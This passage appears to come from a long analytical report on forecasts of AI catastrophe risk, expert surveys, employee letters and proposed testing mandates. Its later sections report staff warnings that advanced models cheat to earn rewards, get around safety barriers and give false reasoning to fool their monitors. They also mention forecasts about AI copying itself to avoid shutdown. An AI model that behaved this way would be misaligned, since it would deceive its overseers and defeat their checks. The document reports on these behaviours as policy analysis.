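The forecasters expected AI to help a good deal, but the trial found no clear benefit. The virologists made the least accurate forecasts even though they knew the work best, perhaps because they underestimated how hard it is for a beginner. However, the groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

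Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the trial's result. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Opinions moved closer together, but the forecasters had also seen one another's answers, so some may have moved towards the group.

The panel's median estimate of the chance of an outbreak would rise to 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and to 1.3% if half succeeded with AI. The forecasters don't expect such results soon. Their median forecast was that 7% of novices would succeed with AI if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. A repeat would therefore show whether they had overcorrected.

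Forecasters have tended to expect too much of novices using AI models and too little of the models themselves on tests. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys scientists, industry leaders and policy researchers. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes from recent benchmark results that the median expert substantially underestimates progress. Overestimating novices makes a risk forecast too high, while underestimating models makes it too low, so readers can't correct the published figures by simply raising or lowering them.

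Careless wording can also add errors. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first report on the panel after critics found that it had misframed one question, according to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The question asked panellists to predict how other panellists would judge the outcome, rather than to estimate the chance of the outcome itself.

Skill at predicting benchmarks or trials is weak evidence of skill at predicting rare disasters. A few years without a major epidemic can't show which forecast is right, because even at a risk of 1.5% a year, there is an 86% chance of a decade without one. The 15 people who did best on questions about the trial gave a lower risk than the full panel, 0.18% against 0.3%, but Parry and colleagues acknowledge that their cut-off for this group was arbitrary. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from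 large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* lists better methods for low-probability forecasts as future work.

### Forecasts of wider catastrophe, and the dissenters

In a survey of May and June 2026, LEAP's panellists also estimated the chance that an AI disaster of any kind would kill more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median estimates for two scenarios. If AI remains a capable assistant in 2030, the median is 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030, the medians are 1%, 5% and 10%.

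The same experts gave a 62% chance of a much smaller disaster by 2050, one that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. They most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and less often someone deliberately using AI as a weapon. Testing a model's knowledge of biology would not prevent infrastructure errors, such as one in a power grid.

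Some panellists thought the largest catastrophes were unlikely because smaller disasters would first lead governments to require protections. A low forecast may therefore depend on the forecaster expecting regulation, in which case it is not a good reason to avoid regulating.

Other people think the risk is low for different reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 forecasters and specialists tried to work out why they disagreed. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Neither side moved far, even after long discussion. One of the best questions they found for narrowing the gap was whether METR or a similar group would find evidence that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but they expected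 the answer to close the gap by only about 5%. If that is typical, a reporting duty would help officials deal with particular dangers but wouldn't settle the larger argument.

Reviews of the evidence give the sceptics some support. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) examined research on chatbots and on specialised AI tools for biology, and found it to be at an early stage, often speculative, and limited in its methods and transparency. Hong and colleagues' trial has since improved the evidence on chatbots.

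*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also reports that most of the panel's forecasts fall far short of AI executives' warnings about imminent superintelligence. About half of the variation in experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The median from such a panel summarises conflicting views, so a regulator should not treat it as a measurement.

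### Forecasts that depend on a law

A government judging a mandate would want forecasts of catastrophic risk with and without it. LEAP's scenarios vary the speed of AI progress, not the rules. The closest attempt to vary the rules may be a workshop that the forecasting site Metaculus held with the Future of Life Institute. Teams there estimated the chance of events such as AI improving itself, depending on whether governments had adopted a given policy. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* reports that about 20 people took part and only a handful answered each question, so the results are weak evidence.

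In the June 2026 proposal *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Jason Abaluck accepts that governments most need to know how a rule would change the risk. But he points out that such forecasts are harder to make, because the answer depends heavily on the rule's details. "A testing mandate", for example, could mean the Hawley–Blumenthal bill or a one-page form.

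Comparing forecasts of risk with and without a law could also mislead, because legislators tend to act when frightened. Suppose, with invented numbers, that dangerous and calm futures are equally likely. A testing law would halve the yearly risk in both, from 2% to 1% in a dangerous future and from 0.2% to 0.1% in a calm one. Legislators pass the law in 80% of dangerous futures but only 20% of calm ones. The average yearly risk would be 0.82% in futures with the law and 0.56% in futures without it. An accurate forecaster would therefore report a higher risk with the law, even though the law halves the risk in both kinds of future.

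Abaluck's own plan relies on forecasts of specific disasters rather than predictions of the effect of laws. AI forecasting systems would have read-only access to each laboratory's code, training runs and research notes, and would estimate the chance of each disaster if current plans went ahead. A high enough estimate would trigger regulatory action, such as a pause. His sample question is whether releasing a model without stronger biosecurity safeguards would contribute to an incident with at least a million deaths. The forecasts would have to be accurate enough to trust as a trigger for regulation, but on his analysis the best AI systems are only about as accurate as the public's median forecast and still worse than superforecasters. He leaves the threshold for action open, though he considers a 10% chance of extinction within a year clearly too high.

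Forecasters are more willing to predict whether governments will act. The LEAP experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Experts who expected a later date argued that companies' voluntary restraint would take the place of state action. The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, issued just after the survey, didn't count as such a restriction because the models were already on sale. In Metaculus' *Will global-catastrophic-risk-focused evaluation of certain AI systems by accredited bodies become mandatory*, 34 forecasters gave a 45% chance that the United States would impose such a requirement before 2035. These figures help companies plan, but they don't measure whether a mandate would improve safety.

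### Which measures experts favour

Experts agree far more about what developers should do. In 2023, Jonas Schuett and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 92 specialists at AI laboratories, universities and civil society groups, and 51 replied. *Coordinated Pausing* reports that 98% of respondents agreed that laboratories should test their models for dangerous capabilities, and 93% agreed that laboratories should pause development if they found sufficiently dangerous ones.

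Schuett and his colleagues chose whom to ask, and people who care about safety practices were probably more likely to answer. The survey also predates most of the evidence about how tests fail. Even a representative sample would not settle the main question, because someone can strongly agree that every developer should run these tests while believing that they catch few dangers, or that a law requiring them would do harm.

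In 2024, Risto Uuk and colleagues asked 76 experts how effective 27 measures would be. The experts worked on subjects from AI safety and weapons to critical infrastructure and discrimination. They rated incident reporting, independent pre-release audits and pre-release risk assessments highest, with more than 60% rating each as effective for every type of risk in the survey. The ratings help in choosing among measures, but they don't show how much risk an audit would remove, or how much of the same work developers would do without a law.

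The public also likes outside scrutiny. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites polls in which Americans preferred evaluation by independent experts to companies' self-assessments, and even to direct government testing. This support may help a bill pass, but most respondents have no special knowledge of whether audits work.

### The July letter

Company staff know things that outside experts don't, including what unreleased models do. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, employees of several frontier developers published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the list made that day by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The next day, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives had signed. The list grew to 1,386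 signatories, including Amodei of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

The statement's signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. They do not call for a pause, and the passages quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* contain no request for compulsory testing or reporting. The signatories disagree among themselves, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

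The letter is better evidence about competition. Its signatories write that companies and countries face "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". People who work under that pressure, including some who run the companies, are well placed to describe it, but they also have an interest in describing it this way, because it excuses a company that does not slow down. The letter also did not commit its signatories to anything. OpenAI backed the effort, and according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare.

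### The warnings of November

On 24 November, Axios published a bleaker report, based on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Infobae's summary, *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes* (2026), many employees no longer believed that the companies could safely release their most powerful unreleased models. Some thought the problems could be solved, while others wanted to stop training new models.

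The sources gave two technical reasons. First, models learn by trial and error to earn rewards, and more capable ones are better at earning them by cheating, even when this means getting around safety barriers. Second, researchers have relied on models' written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the newest systems reveal less of it and sometimes give false reasoning to satisfy their monitors. "They will in fact be able to trick us successfully," one researcher said of models smarter than people, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*.

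OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. It had written on 18 November that it now holds models back when it needs more time and requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training. Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold back a model even if doing so hurt the company. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security. IBTimes UK notes that the article included no response from executives to the staff's further fear that they would put profit before safety.

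Testimony from unnamed sources can establish that a serious internal dispute exists, but not how many employees share the worry. People who talk to a reporter are probably more worried than their colleagues, and "many" could mean dozens out of thousands. Outsiders also can't check what the sources saw. OpenAI's own disclosures about monitoring GPT-6 Astra and AISI's findings on cheating support some of the technical claims, but no public evidence yet supports the judgement that nobody can release the new models safely.

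The companies were also considering keeping future frontier models for internal use as a compromise, so that no pre-release check would apply to them. Anthropic's spokesperson conceded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, responded that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees. A hearing could establish who they are and what they worked on, but they may be unable to discuss unreleased models in public. If employees could make protected reports to a regulator with access to the company's records, officials could compare their accounts with the test results and logs.
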